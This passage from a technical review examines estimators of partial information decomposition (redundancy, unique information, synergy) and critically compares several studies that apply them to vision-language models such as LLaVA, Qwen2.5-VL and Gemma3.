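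Using too few groups loses information. The grouping uses the embeddings but not the answers, so it might sort photographs by scenery when the answer depends on a small object. In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) instead choose groups that preserve information about the target. They compared 13 ways of compressing questionnaire data, and a method of this kind was the most accurate. Its synergy values had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference values. They haven't tested it on neural networks.

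Using too many groups makes chance patterns look like information. Liang and colleagues cite a rule that the number of groups should be about the cube root of the number of cases, which allows only 10 groups for 1,000 cases. Most of the false information counts as synergy, because the table for the pair has far more cells than the table for either source. Suppose the answers are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, with 5,000 cases and 20 groups per source. By a standard approximation, chance alone adds about 0.003 bits to each source's mutual information with the answer, but 0.058 bits to the pair's. The synergy calculated from these values is at least 0.05 bits.

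### BATCH: learn the table

The second estimator, BATCH, works with the embeddings directly. It needs three classifiers, which learn to predict the answer from the first source, from the second, and from both. Liang and colleagues train these beforehand and keep them fixed. BATCH then takes 256 cases at a time and repeats these steps:

1. Set up a table with a row for each image, a column for each text and a layer for each possible answer. It covers all 65,536 pairings of an image with a text, although only 256 of them occurred in the data.
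2. Fill the table with positive numbers from a small neural network. These are a first guess at the probabilities Q.
3. Rescale the rows so that each image's answers match the image-only classifier, then the columns so that each text's answers match the text-only classifier, and alternate until both fit. This procedure, Sinkhorn's algorithm, keeps Q in the set Δ.
4. Calculate I_Q(X1,X2;Y), the information that the pair would provide under Q, and adjust the network to lower it.

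When I_Q stops falling, the atoms follow:

U1 = I_Q − I(X2;Y)

U2 = I_Q − I(X1;Y)

R = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I_Q

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I_Q

(Both Liang and colleagues and Xiu and colleagues print I_Q itself as the formula for R in their appendices. This must be a misprint, because the atoms would usually add up to too much, and the published results don't fit it.)

These formulas show how estimation errors affect each atom. If the network doesn't reach the true minimum, I_Q is too high, so both unique atoms are too high and R and S are too low, all by the same amount. If the two-input classifier is weak, I(X1,X2;Y) is too low, which lowers only S. Liang and colleagues therefore advise trying stronger classifiers until S stops rising.

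Synergy is the only BROJA atom that requires cases with both inputs and the answer, because the others depend only on the source-target pairs. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review, describes a proof that synergy cannot in general be recovered from labelled single inputs and unlabelled pairs of inputs. Such data give only upper and lower bounds on synergy.

### Gaussian and flow estimators

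Gaussian variables need no counting, because their averages and covariances determine their whole distribution. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues write each source as a multiple of the target plus noise. Each source's joint distribution with the target then determines everything except the correlation between the two sources' noise. Their estimator, Thin-PID, looks for the correlation that makes the two sources together least informative about the target. Zhao and colleagues proved that it is enough to consider Gaussian candidates for Q, which an earlier method had assumed without proof. In tests with known answers, Thin-PID's errors were below 10⁻¹² bits, and it ran more than ten times faster than the earlier method when both sources had over 100 dimensions.

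Real embeddings are rarely Gaussian, so the same paper adds Flow-PID. It trains a normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network, for each source and for the target until each source-target pair looks approximately Gaussian, and then applies Thin-PID. In a test on distorted Gaussian data with sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, Flow-PID estimated 4.34 bits of redundancy (true value 5.71), 0.36 bits of unique information for the first source (true value 1.01), none for the second (true value 0), and 0.25 bits of synergy (true value 0.57). The earlier Gaussian method, applied directly, attributed 1.97 bits of unique information to the second source, which truly had none. Across four such tests, Flow-PID found between two thirds and three quarters of the total information.

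Flow-PID's theoretical guarantee covers continuous targets, but a classifier's answers are discrete, and no invertible transformation can turn two separate values into a normal distribution. On MUStARD, a set of video clips labeled "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", Flow-PID's atoms for sound and text add up to 1.88 bits. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit, so at least one of these values must be too high.

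Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the density of the data around each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) applies them to a different redundancy measure. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (2024) handles continuous sources with a discrete target, the combination found in most classifiers. In thousands of dimensions, however, most points tend to be about equally far apart, which makes these distances less useful. For more than two sources, *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives formulas that need only the covariances, if all the variables are jointly Gaussian.

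### Tests against known answers

CVX and BATCH both recover the BROJA atoms of AND, OR and exclusive-or to the two decimals that Liang and colleagues report. But each source in these tests has only two possible values, so the tests can't show whether the estimators miss detail in more complex inputs.

Their harder test uses inputs of 100 numbers each. Each input mixes its own hidden vector with one that both inputs share. The designers count all the information as redundant if the label depends only on the shared vector, unique if the label depends on one input's own vector, and synergistic if it depends on both inputs' own vectors. Zhao and colleagues later ran Flow-PID on the same design. Each entry lists R, U1, U2 and S in bits.

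| Design | Stated truth | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.58, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.29, 0.02, 0.02, 0 | 0.51, 0, 0, 0 |
| Unique to X1 | 0, 0.56, 0, 0 | 0, 0.16, 0, 0.05 | 0, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0, 0.49, 0, 0 |
| Synergistic | 0, 0, 0, 0.56 | 0.07, 0, 0.01, 0.14 | 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.15 | 0.12, 0, 0, 0.30 |

All three estimators give the correct atom the largest value, but the values themselves are much less accurate. CVX and BATCH find about a quarter of the stated synergy, and BATCH classifies only half of the information it finds in the synergistic data as synergy. CVX also finds 0.05 bits of synergy in data that has none. Liang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels, but the chance patterns described above could produce a similar amount.

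The stated truth is itself doubtful, though, because the designers didn't calculate it from the probabilities. They trained models on the data and converted the best accuracy to bits with the formula log₂(accuracy) + 1, which gives an upper limit. An accuracy of 75% gives 0.585 bits. But if 75% is the best accuracy anyone could reach on a balanced yes-or-no label, the real figure must lie between 0.19 bits (when every prediction is 75% certain) and 0.5 bits (when half the cases are certain and the rest are 50/50). BATCH's total of about 0.3 bits is inside that range. Flow-PID's 0.51 bits on the redundant data is closer to the stated truth but may be too high.

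The same arithmetic weakens an argument for Flow-PID's higher totals on real data. Zhao and colleagues point out that models exceed 75% accuracy on many datasets where BATCH finds less than 0.5 bits. Around 75% accuracy on a yes-or-no question can require much less than 0.5 bits.

The "purely synergistic" data may not be purely synergistic either. The label is 1 when the average of the transformed hidden values is at least zero. If the transformation treats each value separately, the label depends on the sign of a sum of two parts, one from each input. A large positive part from one input then makes a label of 1 likely whatever the other contains, unlike in exclusive-or. With two equal Gaussian parts and no noise, each input alone provides 0.279 bits about the label, and BROJA gives 0.279 bits of redundancy and 0.721 bits of synergy. Noise in the label would push the redundant share up toward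 a half. Flow-PID's redundant share on these data is 29% and BATCH's is 37%, so some of what looks like error in the table may be correct.

On real data there is no known answer, but the estimators can at least be compared with each other. They disagree widely on VQA 2.0, with the correct labels as the target:

| Estimator | R | Unique, both inputs | S | Total | Synergy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
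| CVX | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 6.58 | 75% |
| BATCH | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Flow-PID | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 61% |

The often-quoted figure of 75% synergy is therefore the CVX result. It also conflicts with Liang and colleagues' description of the experiment. They write that they kept only questions with the answer "yes" or "no", which would limit the total to 1 bit, but a total of 6.58 bits requires at least 96 different answers. On CLEVR, a similar dataset with computer-drawn scenes, the estimate was 6.19 bits with CVX and 0.06 with BATCH.

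Liang and colleagues recommend using the estimates mainly to see which atom is largest. They compared the largest atom with the ratings of human annotators, who judged how redundant, unique or synergistic the inputs were in sample cases. It matched the annotators' first choice for four of six datasets and their second choice for the other two, which concern humour and sarcasm. On these two, the annotators disagreed about whether the text was enough or the video was needed too.

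### Re-describing the inputs

Even with a perfect estimator, the atoms depend on which variables are chosen as sources. Liang and colleagues show this with two overlapping clouds of points on a plane. The sources are a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the target is the cloud it came from. If the clouds lie side by side, nearly all the information is unique to the horizontal coordinate. If the line between them is at 45 degrees, redundancy and synergy are at their highest.

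They then describe the same points by angle and distance from the centre. In one version, the angle gives only a line through the centre, and the sign of the distance shows which side of the centre the point is on. Redundancy is zero in this version, and the angle has no unique information. In the usual version, where the angle covers the full circle and the distance is never negative, almost all the information is unique to the angle. Both versions contain the same total information as the original coordinates.

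Re-encoding the sources can turn unique information into synergy, even when no information is lost. Suppose the sources A and B are independent fair bits and the target is A, so A has 1 bit of unique information. Now replace A with C, which is 0 if A and B match and 1 if they differ. C and B together still determine both original bits, but the target is now the exclusive-or of C and B, so the whole bit is synergy.

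In both examples, the new description mixes the original sources. Reversible changes within one source don't change the atoms. Zhao and colleagues prove this for smooth changes to continuous variables. For discrete variables, such a change only renames the values, as when every question is rewritten in a reversible code. But an embedding taken from a layer where the model has combined image and text can mix the sources, just as polar coordinates do. Averaging and clustering are not reversible, so they can also change the atoms.

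### BATCH for vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues adapted BATCH to measure how vision-language models arrive at their own answers. They use multiple-choice questions because BATCH needs a fixed list of possible answers. The first source is the average embedding of the image patches, and the second is the average embedding of the words. Instead of using trained classifiers, they run the model itself three times, once with both inputs, once with only the image, and once with only the text.

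The model always expects both inputs, so testing it on one requires a substitute for the other. One method replaces each embedding of the missing input with random Gaussian noise that has the same average and spread in every dimension as real embeddings of that kind. It then scores the listed options and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Rescaling could turn a tiny preference among options with almost no probability into a confident answer, so if the original scores add up to less than 0.3, the method assigns the same probability to every option.

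They also estimate how often the model gives each answer by averaging its predicted probabilities instead of counting its top choices. If a model gives every option the same probability, a program that breaks ties by taking the first option would always record A, making uncertainty look like a strong preference.

To check the pipeline, they varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 and tried other ways of summarising the embeddings. For four models, the synergy on one dataset and the language's unique information on another barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, had a synergy of 1.112 every time. This stability is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the embeddings affect only the learned table, while the three mutual informations come from the model's predictions in the three runs. The checks also didn't vary the noise that two of those runs depend on.

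### When masked predictions don't fit the model

The three equations hold only if all the mutual informations come from one joint distribution. The image-only prediction then has to be the model's average answer to that image, over the texts that go with it:

p(y|x1) = Σ p(x2|x1) p(y|x1,x2)

where the sum runs over the texts x2. In the original method, a classifier trained on images and answers estimates this average. The adapted method uses the model's response to an image accompanied by noise, which can be very different.

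If the earlier model that reads the colour of dogs is always asked "Is the dog brown?", the only information is 1 bit unique to the image. When noise replaces the question, the model has no question to answer and guesses, so the image alone seems to provide 0 bits. The question alone also provides 0 bits, and the pair provides 1. These are the figures for exclusive-or, so the equations count the image's unique bit as synergy.

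An error can also credit one input with information that came from the other. Suppose another model always follows the picture when it has one. Without the picture, it answers confidently from the question's wording, saying "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest. Without the question, it guesses. If we use the masked predictions as estimates, the picture provides 0 bits and the question provides 1 bit. The two inputs together provide 1 bit, so the equations assign all of it to the question, even though the question never affects the answer when the picture is present.

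Something like this may have happened in an example from Xiu and colleagues about identifying Massachusetts on a map. Gemma3 strongly preferred Vermont without the map but answered correctly with it. Xiu and colleagues report high unique information for language and interpret this as the image overriding a mistaken expectation. That is a plausible account of the model's behavior, but information about its initial preference for Vermont isn't information about its final answer.

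Another of their examples, a question about a car and a window, has an inconsistency in the numbers. All four models gave each of the four options a probability of 25% when they had only the image. If the image-only prediction is the same for every image, no image provides any information by itself, and its unique information must be zero. Yet the reported value is 0.57 for Gemma3-4B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A mismatch between the masked predictions and the model's overall answers could produce such values. Suppose a model picks option A in 70% of cases and each of the others in 10%. Comparing a constant prediction of 25% with these frequencies gives:

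¼ log₂(0.25/0.7) + ¾ log₂(0.25/0.1) = 0.62 bits

The image would seem to provide 0.62 bits even though changing it never changed the prediction.

Averaging the predictions over the whole dataset can expose some of these cases, because the image-only, text-only and full-model predictions should all give the same share of each answer. If the image-only predictions average 50% "yes" and the text-only predictions 80%, BATCH's third step has no solution, because the table's total for "yes" can't be both 50% and 80%. A model can pass this check and still be one of these cases, as the dog-colour model does if half the dogs are brown and its guesses are evenly split.

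Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their atoms describe the model under this kind of masking, not under natural single inputs. They had reason to avoid extra classifiers, which add their own errors. But a small classifier trained to predict the dog-colour model's answers from the images would learn that brown dogs get a "yes" and so recover the missing bit. Another option is to pair each image with many real questions that make sense for it and average the answers.

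### When some inputs are missing from the data

Estimates can also be wrong because researchers often keep only the cases in which every input is present. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) point out in *ICYM2I* that this is risky when one input affects whether another gets recorded. In breast cancer screening, for example, doctors take a biopsy only if the mammogram looks abnormal, so cases with both are mostly abnormal ones.

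In a simulation of 10,000 cases of AND, a complete record was four times as likely for one value of X1 as for the other. With all the data, the estimator gave 0.26 bits of redundancy, at most 0.05 bits of unique information for either input, and 0.47 bits of synergy. With only the complete cases, redundancy fell to 0.15 bits and synergy to 0.36, while one input's unique information rose to 0.44.

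The moderation system would show the same effect if its operators stored a post's text mainly when the image showed a weapon. In most complete records the weapon would then be present, the threat would decide the answer, and the system would look as if it relied on the text. (The published table assigns the 0.44 bits to X1, but its two columns for unique information appear to be swapped, since X2 alone predicted the answer much better in the same test.)

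Choi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to be complete. A case with a 20% chance of a complete record counts five times, and one with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. In the simulation, this brought redundancy back to 0.27, unique information to 0.03 for each input and synergy to 0.45. The correction requires that every kind of case has some chance of being complete, and that this chance depends only on recorded information. The correction would work for a self-driving car whose laser sensor fails in heavy rain that the camera can see. If the sensor fails in extreme temperatures that nobody recorded, the bias remains.

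## What have decompositions found in vision-language models, and why do they disagree?

Three studies have decomposed the behaviour of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results look incompatible. In one, synergy is the largest atom. In another, about 82% of the information is unique to language and there is little synergy. In the third, text and image contribute almost equally. The results differ mostly because the studies measured different things.

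### Synergy and accuracy across 26 models

Xiu and colleagues applied their adapted version of BATCH to 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four multiple-choice datasets: MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether an object is in the picture), Reefknot (how objects in the picture relate to each other), and PMC-VQA (medical images). The target was the option the model chose.

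Synergy made up a much larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where language-unique information was higher. Redundancy and vision-unique information were generally small, although redundancy was noticeable on POPE. The table shows the rank correlation between several quantities and accuracy across the 26 models. A correlation of 1 means the quantity puts the models in the same order as accuracy does, and −1 means it puts them in the opposite order.

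| Dataset | Synergy | Language-unique | Total information | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.63 | −0.76 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.70 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.35 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.56 | −0.59 |

On MMBench and POPE, the more accurate models clearly had more synergy. On Reefknot, all the correlations were weak enough to be due to chance, and on PMC-VQA, total information tracked accuracy better than either atom did. Co-information tracked accuracy better than synergy on PMC-VQA and about as well on the other datasets. Since co-information requires no redundancy measure, people who reject BROJA can still accept most of this finding.

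The multiple-choice format helps explain the values of the atoms. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a dog, and the options are "A. brown, B. white" half the time and "A. white, B. brown" the other half. The picture shows the dog's colour and the text shows which letter goes with each colour, so neither alone is enough to determine the correct letter. The letter is an exclusive-or of the two, so the whole bit is synergy, even if the model only uses the picture to read off a colour.

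More generally, if the picture alone gives no information about the letter, R and U1 must both be zero, and synergy is everything the picture adds once the text is known. The same is roughly true of POPE, where the picture alone doesn't show which object the question will name.

### How far is the image-removal result built in?

As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The loss correlated with synergy at 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA (rank correlations). They conclude that synergy captures how much a model's decisions rely on vision.

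Much of this correlation arises because synergy and the check make similar comparisons. When R and U1 are small, synergy measures how much a model's answers change when noise replaces the picture. The check also compares answers with and without the picture.

Synergy and the loss of accuracy differ, though, because a picture that changes one wrong answer into another adds only to synergy. The strong correlations show that, on MMBench and POPE, the models whose answers depend most on the picture also tend to gain the most correct answers from it, but not that those models combine picture and text in any deeper sense. Removing an input reveals U1 + S, so a model that only reads off colours would do just as badly without the picture.

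Some of the correlation that Xiu and colleagues found between accuracy and synergy may also come from differences in how well models follow the answer format. They counted an answer as correct only if its first token was the right letter, but some older models, such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu, tend to reply in free-form text. A model that does this scores badly on accuracy and also gives the listed letters little probability. When that probability falls below a threshold, the method treats all options as equally likely, which leaves no information to decompose.

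### Differences between families, sizes, layers and training stages

The InternVL and Qwen-VL families had consistently more synergy than Gemma3 and Cambrian, and less language-unique information. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.63 for Cambrian-34B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3-4B had 1.86 bits of language-unique information, close to the 2-bit maximum for four options.

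A model that guesses confidently when noise replaces the picture can get a high figure whatever it does with a real one, so this result doesn't establish that the text almost completely determines Gemma's answers to questions about medical images. Some of the absolute values also can't be right as averages. In the car-and-window example from Reefknot, the atoms add up to 2.44 bits for Gemma3-4B and 2.23 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both above the 2-bit maximum.

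Larger models in the same family usually had more synergy. Xiu and colleagues compared small, medium and very large versions of five model families on MMBench and POPE, for a total of ten steps up in size. Accuracy and synergy's share both rose in eight of these steps, while the share of language-unique information fell in six. The largest change was in InternVL2.5 between 2 and 8 billion parameters, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points and synergy's share by 36.8 points.

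Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to see where synergy arises inside a model. The lens converts the network's state at an intermediate layer directly into an answer, skipping the remaining layers. In LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, language-unique information built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, while synergy jumped at the last layer. InternVL3-2B did not show the drop. Xiu and colleagues interpret the jump as a final step that fuses image and text. It may partly be an effect of the lens, because the model is trained to convert only the last layer's output into words. For two other models, the lens gave no meaningful intermediate answers.

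They also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 and decomposed its answers at four points in each of the two stages. The first stage trains only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model on questions and instructions about pictures. Synergy stayed negligible throughout the first stage and rose during the second. The 7B model gained more synergy, and the 13B model gained more language-unique information.

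Xiu and colleagues conclude that models learn to fuse image and text during instruction tuning. However, language-unique information was also low throughout the first stage, even though the language model could already process text. This is possibly because the model hadn't yet learned to answer with a letter, so the equal-probability rule would keep every atom near zero. If so, instruction tuning could have taught the answer format as well as fusion, and the decomposition can't separate the two effects.

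### Language-unique information in LLaVA's layers

*How Vision Becomes Language* decomposes the network's internal states. It studies LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of question from GQA. For each model, it uses at least 900 questions of each type that the model answered correctly. At each layer, one source is the average state at the image positions, and the other is the average state at the question positions. The target is the correct answer, which the main text treats as a label and the appendix treats as the model's score for that answer.

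The estimator, called PID Flow, has three steps:

1. Compress each average state with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation (here 95% of it).
2. Use a normalizing flow to reshape the data until they are approximately Gaussian.
3. Calculate mutual information from the correlation ρ between the transformed variables, using I(A;B) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), and apply a redundancy measure to get the atoms.

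Vision-unique information was highest at the start of the network and then declined. Language-unique information reached a low point around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. At the last layer, it made up about 82% of the total, while vision-unique information made up about 6%. The two models' curves had an average correlation of 0.96. The researchers call this pattern modal transduction. In their account, the model translates visual information into its language representations early on and then reasons in those representations, with little fusion at the end.

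The published figures need some correction. The abstract reports synergy below 2% of the total, but in the LLaVA-1.5 results it is above 2% for all six question types. The figures also don't match the redundancy measure. The appendix defines R by the minimum rule, under which one of the unique atoms must be zero, yet both are positive for five of the six question types.

Adding the published atoms gives the mutual informations, from which we can calculate what the minimum rule would have given. The last column of the table shows these values.

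| Question type | Total (bits) | Language-unique | Synergy, as published | Synergy, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 19.0 | 74.5% | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| Choose a category | 32.0 | 48.1% | 11.1% | 27.7% |
| Choose a relation | 20.1 | 93.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Compare attributes | 25.6 | 95.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Logical question about objects | 13.6 | 92.7% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Name an attribute | 23.3 | 97.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

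Applied to the average amounts for the six types, the minimum rule would raise synergy from 6% of the total to 12% and lower language-unique information to 75%. No measure with non-negative atoms could make the language-unique share smaller than that, so language dominates at the last layer under any such measure, provided the mutual information values are right.

The estimates of 14 to 32 bits are probably far too high. If the target is a label, they are impossible, because even 1,000 equally common answers would contain only 10 bits. If the target is a continuous score, there is no fixed limit, but the Gaussian formula gives 20 bits only when 1 − ρ² is 2⁻⁴⁰. The states would have to explain all but about a trillionth of the score's variance.

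One possible cause is that the flows described in the appendix transform a source and the target together, which can change their mutual information. *How Vision Becomes Language* advises caution about the absolute values and relies instead on trends across layers.

### Blocking the route from image to question

The researchers tested their account with an attention knockout on LLaVA-1.6-7B. They blocked attention from the image to the question in all 32 layers, which should stop the model from copying visual information into the question's positions. They predicted that vision-unique information would rise because it would stay at the image positions, and that synergy and total information would also rise as the model resorted to less efficient ways of combining its inputs.

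Vision-unique information, synergy and the total all rose for two of the six question types. For questions about relations, they rose by 18%, 26% and 9%, and for logical questions by 8%, 10% and 4%. When the model had to name an attribute, synergy and the total rose, but vision-unique information stayed at zero. When it had to choose an attribute or a category, only vision-unique information rose, which the researchers attribute to the high redundancy in these tasks. For comparisons, all three fell.

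The change in language-unique information matters more. If most of this information at the last layer is translated vision, blocking the main route for translation should reduce it substantially. Instead, the change ranged from a fall of 3% to a rise of nearly 10%. Either the visual information reached the question's positions by another route, or much of what the estimator counts as language-unique never came from the picture. The knockout shows that the estimates respond somewhat to the intervention, but it only weakly supports the translation account.

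### A nearly even split between text and image

A study from November 2025 gives a third picture of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Like CVX, the method of Amit and colleagues groups embeddings and counts combinations, but it also groups the model's outputs and calculates the BROJA atoms by alternating between two simple updates. They then summarise the result as a share:

text's share = U_text / (U_text + U_image)

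For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text's share was 57.9% on GQA and between 52% and 60% on the other datasets. Applying the same formula to the last-layer figures in *How Vision Becomes Language* for the same model on GQA questions would give 93%. The layer-by-layer results also differ. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, text-unique and image-unique information stayed roughly level through LLaVA's layers, with no late surge in either.

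Amit and colleagues set out to capture interactions as well as separate contributions, but the share leaves out redundancy and synergy. It is also unreliable when both unique atoms are small. In one of their tests, the output is the sum of two independent inputs with the same bell-curve distribution, and each input gets a share of about 50%. Under BROJA, neither input has unique information here, because both have the same relationship to the output. The true share is therefore 0 divided by 0, so the 50% must come from estimation errors of similar size.

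Something similar may be happening with the real models. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with "Lorem ipsum" filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. Filler can't help answer the question, so its share should have been close to zero. Across four models and all the datasets, the text's share was always between 48% and 66%. These scores are poor evidence for Amit and colleagues' conclusion that the models are balanced, because the score stays near 50% even when the text is meaningless. The models could still be balanced.

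### Why the results for the same model differ

The three studies used different sources, targets and estimators:

| Study | Sources | Target | Estimator and measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text inputs, with noise replacing each in turn | The model's choice of option | BATCH, BROJA |
| *How Vision Becomes Language* | Average states at image and question positions in each layer | The correct answer, or the model's score for it | PID Flow, minimum rule (as stated) |
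| Amit and colleagues | Clusters of image and text embeddings | Clusters of output embeddings | Counts and alternating updates, BROJA |

The same network can show synergy or language-unique information, depending on which variables are chosen as sources. A sarcasm detector that checks whether the moods of a picture and its caption match has 1 bit of synergy as a function of its inputs. Suppose the network computes the answer at layer 20 and stores it at the text positions, while the image positions still hold only the mood of the picture. The text states are then enough to determine the answer, and the image states alone give no information about it. A decomposition of layer 21 would therefore find 1 bit of language-unique information and no synergy, which is as correct as the 1 bit of synergy found from the inputs.

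"Language-unique" information in a late layer is thus available at the question's positions and not at the image's, but it need not have come from the text. The translation account depends on this distinction, because it holds that question tokens already carry visual evidence by then. The image positions also hold little at the last layer, as expected, since the model produces its answer from the final text position and makes almost no further use of the image positions.

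Xiu and colleagues always mask the original inputs, but their target changes from layer to layer because it is the answer each layer would give. *How Vision Becomes Language* keeps the target fixed and changes the sources. This difference is how synergy can jump at LLaVA-1.5's last layer in one study while language-unique information rises sharply in the other.

But the choice of sources can't be the whole explanation. *How Vision Becomes Language* found that synergy was below 15% of the total at every layer, including layer 0, which it defines as the embeddings before any Transformer layer has processed them. No translation can have taken place at that point, and the sources are much the same as Xiu and colleagues' input embeddings.

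The form of the answer probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. Many GQA questions name the possible answers, as in "Is the shirt red or blue?" Suppose the dataset has 64 equally common answers, so that each answer contains 6 bits, and each question narrows them to two. The text then supplies 5 bits and the picture can add only 1, so language supplies 83% of the information even if the model relies completely on the picture to choose between the two colours. If the same question labelled the colours "A" and "B" in random order and asked for the letter, the answer would contain 1 bit, and all of it would be synergy.

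The Gaussian formula is another likely cause. It uses only correlations. When the answer is the exclusive-or of two independent, evenly split inputs, no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the answer, so the formula would give 0 bits for the two sources together and miss the synergy. Reshaping each variable separately doesn't help, because each source remains independent of the answer. PID Flow can detect some kinds of synergy, such as when one source helps cancel noise in the other, but a low synergy figure from it is weak evidence that a model doesn't combine its inputs.

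The redundancy measure matters less here, since even the minimum rule raises average synergy only to 12%.

### GeoPID: directions in place of atoms

In October 2026, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, examined 22 models on 14 benchmarks with a method based on geometry. A network's state at each position is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method asks which directions in that space the image and text use:

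1. Find the 64 main directions along which the image states vary, and the 64 main directions for the text states.
2. Label the directions that are nearly the same for both as shared. Label the main image directions at right angles to the text's directions as vision-unique, and find the text-unique directions in the same way.
3. Take the state at the last input position, keep only the part that lies along one set of directions, and measure how well it separates cases with different correct answers.
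4. For synergy, keep only the part outside the main directions of image and text combined. Measure it in the same way, then subtract the value obtained after shuffling the images among the questions.

The four results are separate measurements and don't satisfy the equations of partial information decomposition. For questions that require looking at the picture, they were 0.22 (redundant), 1.34 (vision-unique), 0.90 (text-unique) and 3.56 (synergistic) times the total information in the state, or about six times in all. Shared directions are also different from shared information. A picture and a caption could both show that an animal is a dog but use different directions, or they could use the same direction for unrelated facts.

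Kim and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to classify 11,372 questions by the evidence they require. Synergy relative to the total was 3.56 when a question required looking at the picture and 3.55 when it required combining picture and text, but 2.24 when the text alone was enough. The method measures synergy by the effect of supplying the wrong picture, so it responds to any reliance on the right one. It is therefore closer to ablation than to a measure of the kind of synergy found in exclusive-or.

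They also compared the measurements with the accuracy lost when a blank image replaced the picture. Across all 308 model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation was 0.73 for synergy, 0.70 for total information, 0.66 for text-unique information and 0.63 for vision-unique information. Oddly, text-unique information tracked this accuracy loss slightly better than vision-unique information did. A plausible reason is that better models score higher on all the measurements and also have more accuracy to lose.

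Xiu and colleagues found high language-unique information on Reefknot, and they attribute it to a reliance on language-side knowledge and priors. That is true in a sense, but the classification of questions also helps to explain the result. Of the 700 Reefknot questions, 481 could be answered from the text alone, and the text strongly suggested the answer to another 164. The corresponding figures were 71 and 24 for 700 questions from MMBench, and zero for POPE. Even a model with excellent vision would show high language-unique information if the text of the question often reveals the answer.

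Kim and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour by amplifying the vision-unique part of the image states at one layer. When they tuned the layer and strength on 100 labelled questions for each model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 7.63%. Most of this gain came from three ViGoRL models, which had extra training in visually grounded reasoning. When the settings were instead chosen by a fixed rule, those three gained between 22 and 45 percentage points on average, while the other 19 gained about 0.8.

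Among the models that depended most on text, the amplification raised accuracy on questions that required the picture by 13.1 points with the right picture and 1.0 with the wrong one. This is good evidence that it helped them use the picture. But accuracy also rose by 17.7 points with the wrong picture on questions that needed no picture. These models chose their most frequent option 72% of the time before the amplification and 54% after it, although no option was correct more than 39% of the time, so part of the improvement came from repeating one option less often.

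### Adding redundancy to the training data

Ryan and colleagues used decomposition to change a model's training data. They reasoned that a model would handle unclear or damaged inputs better if the text repeated some of the information in the picture, so they had models write captions for the training pictures and added the captions to the text.

In a set of hateful and harmless memes, captions from a large model raised redundancy from 0.055 to 0.232 in the training data and lowered vision-unique information from 0.347 to 0.171. These quantities measure information about the correct labels, not about any model's decisions. The estimates are also somewhat unreliable, since meaningless random text raised redundancy too. On the validation data, random text raised it by 42%, compared with 40% for a small model's captions and 109% for the large model's.

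Captions don't always create redundancy. In a set of humorous videos where synergy was the largest atom, adding captions left redundancy at zero and raised text-unique information from 0.0004 to 0.0034. Ryan and colleagues therefore designed their selection method to caption only examples where vision-unique information is the largest atom. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, so for general training they captioned a fixed share of examples instead.

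They then trained models of several sizes with captions added to 0%, 25% or 50% of the examples and tested them on misleading questions and pictures. The figures are changes relative to training without added captions.

| Models and share captioned | Accuracy | Visual errors | Language errors | Mixed errors | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, 25% | +2.7% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% | +8.5% |
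| SmolVLM, 50% | +4.0% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% | +16.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 25% | +2.4% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% | +6.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 50% | +2.5% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% | +5.5% |

With more captions, SmolVLM made fewer visual errors and gave more consistent answers, but it made more errors from language and from both inputs together. This fits with the models having started to rely more on the text. For LLaVA-OneVision, however, doubling the share of captioned examples removed most of the reduction in visual errors. The redundant captions seem to have changed the kinds of mistakes the models made more than the number.

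## What has been found with sound, video, clinical data and inside other networks?

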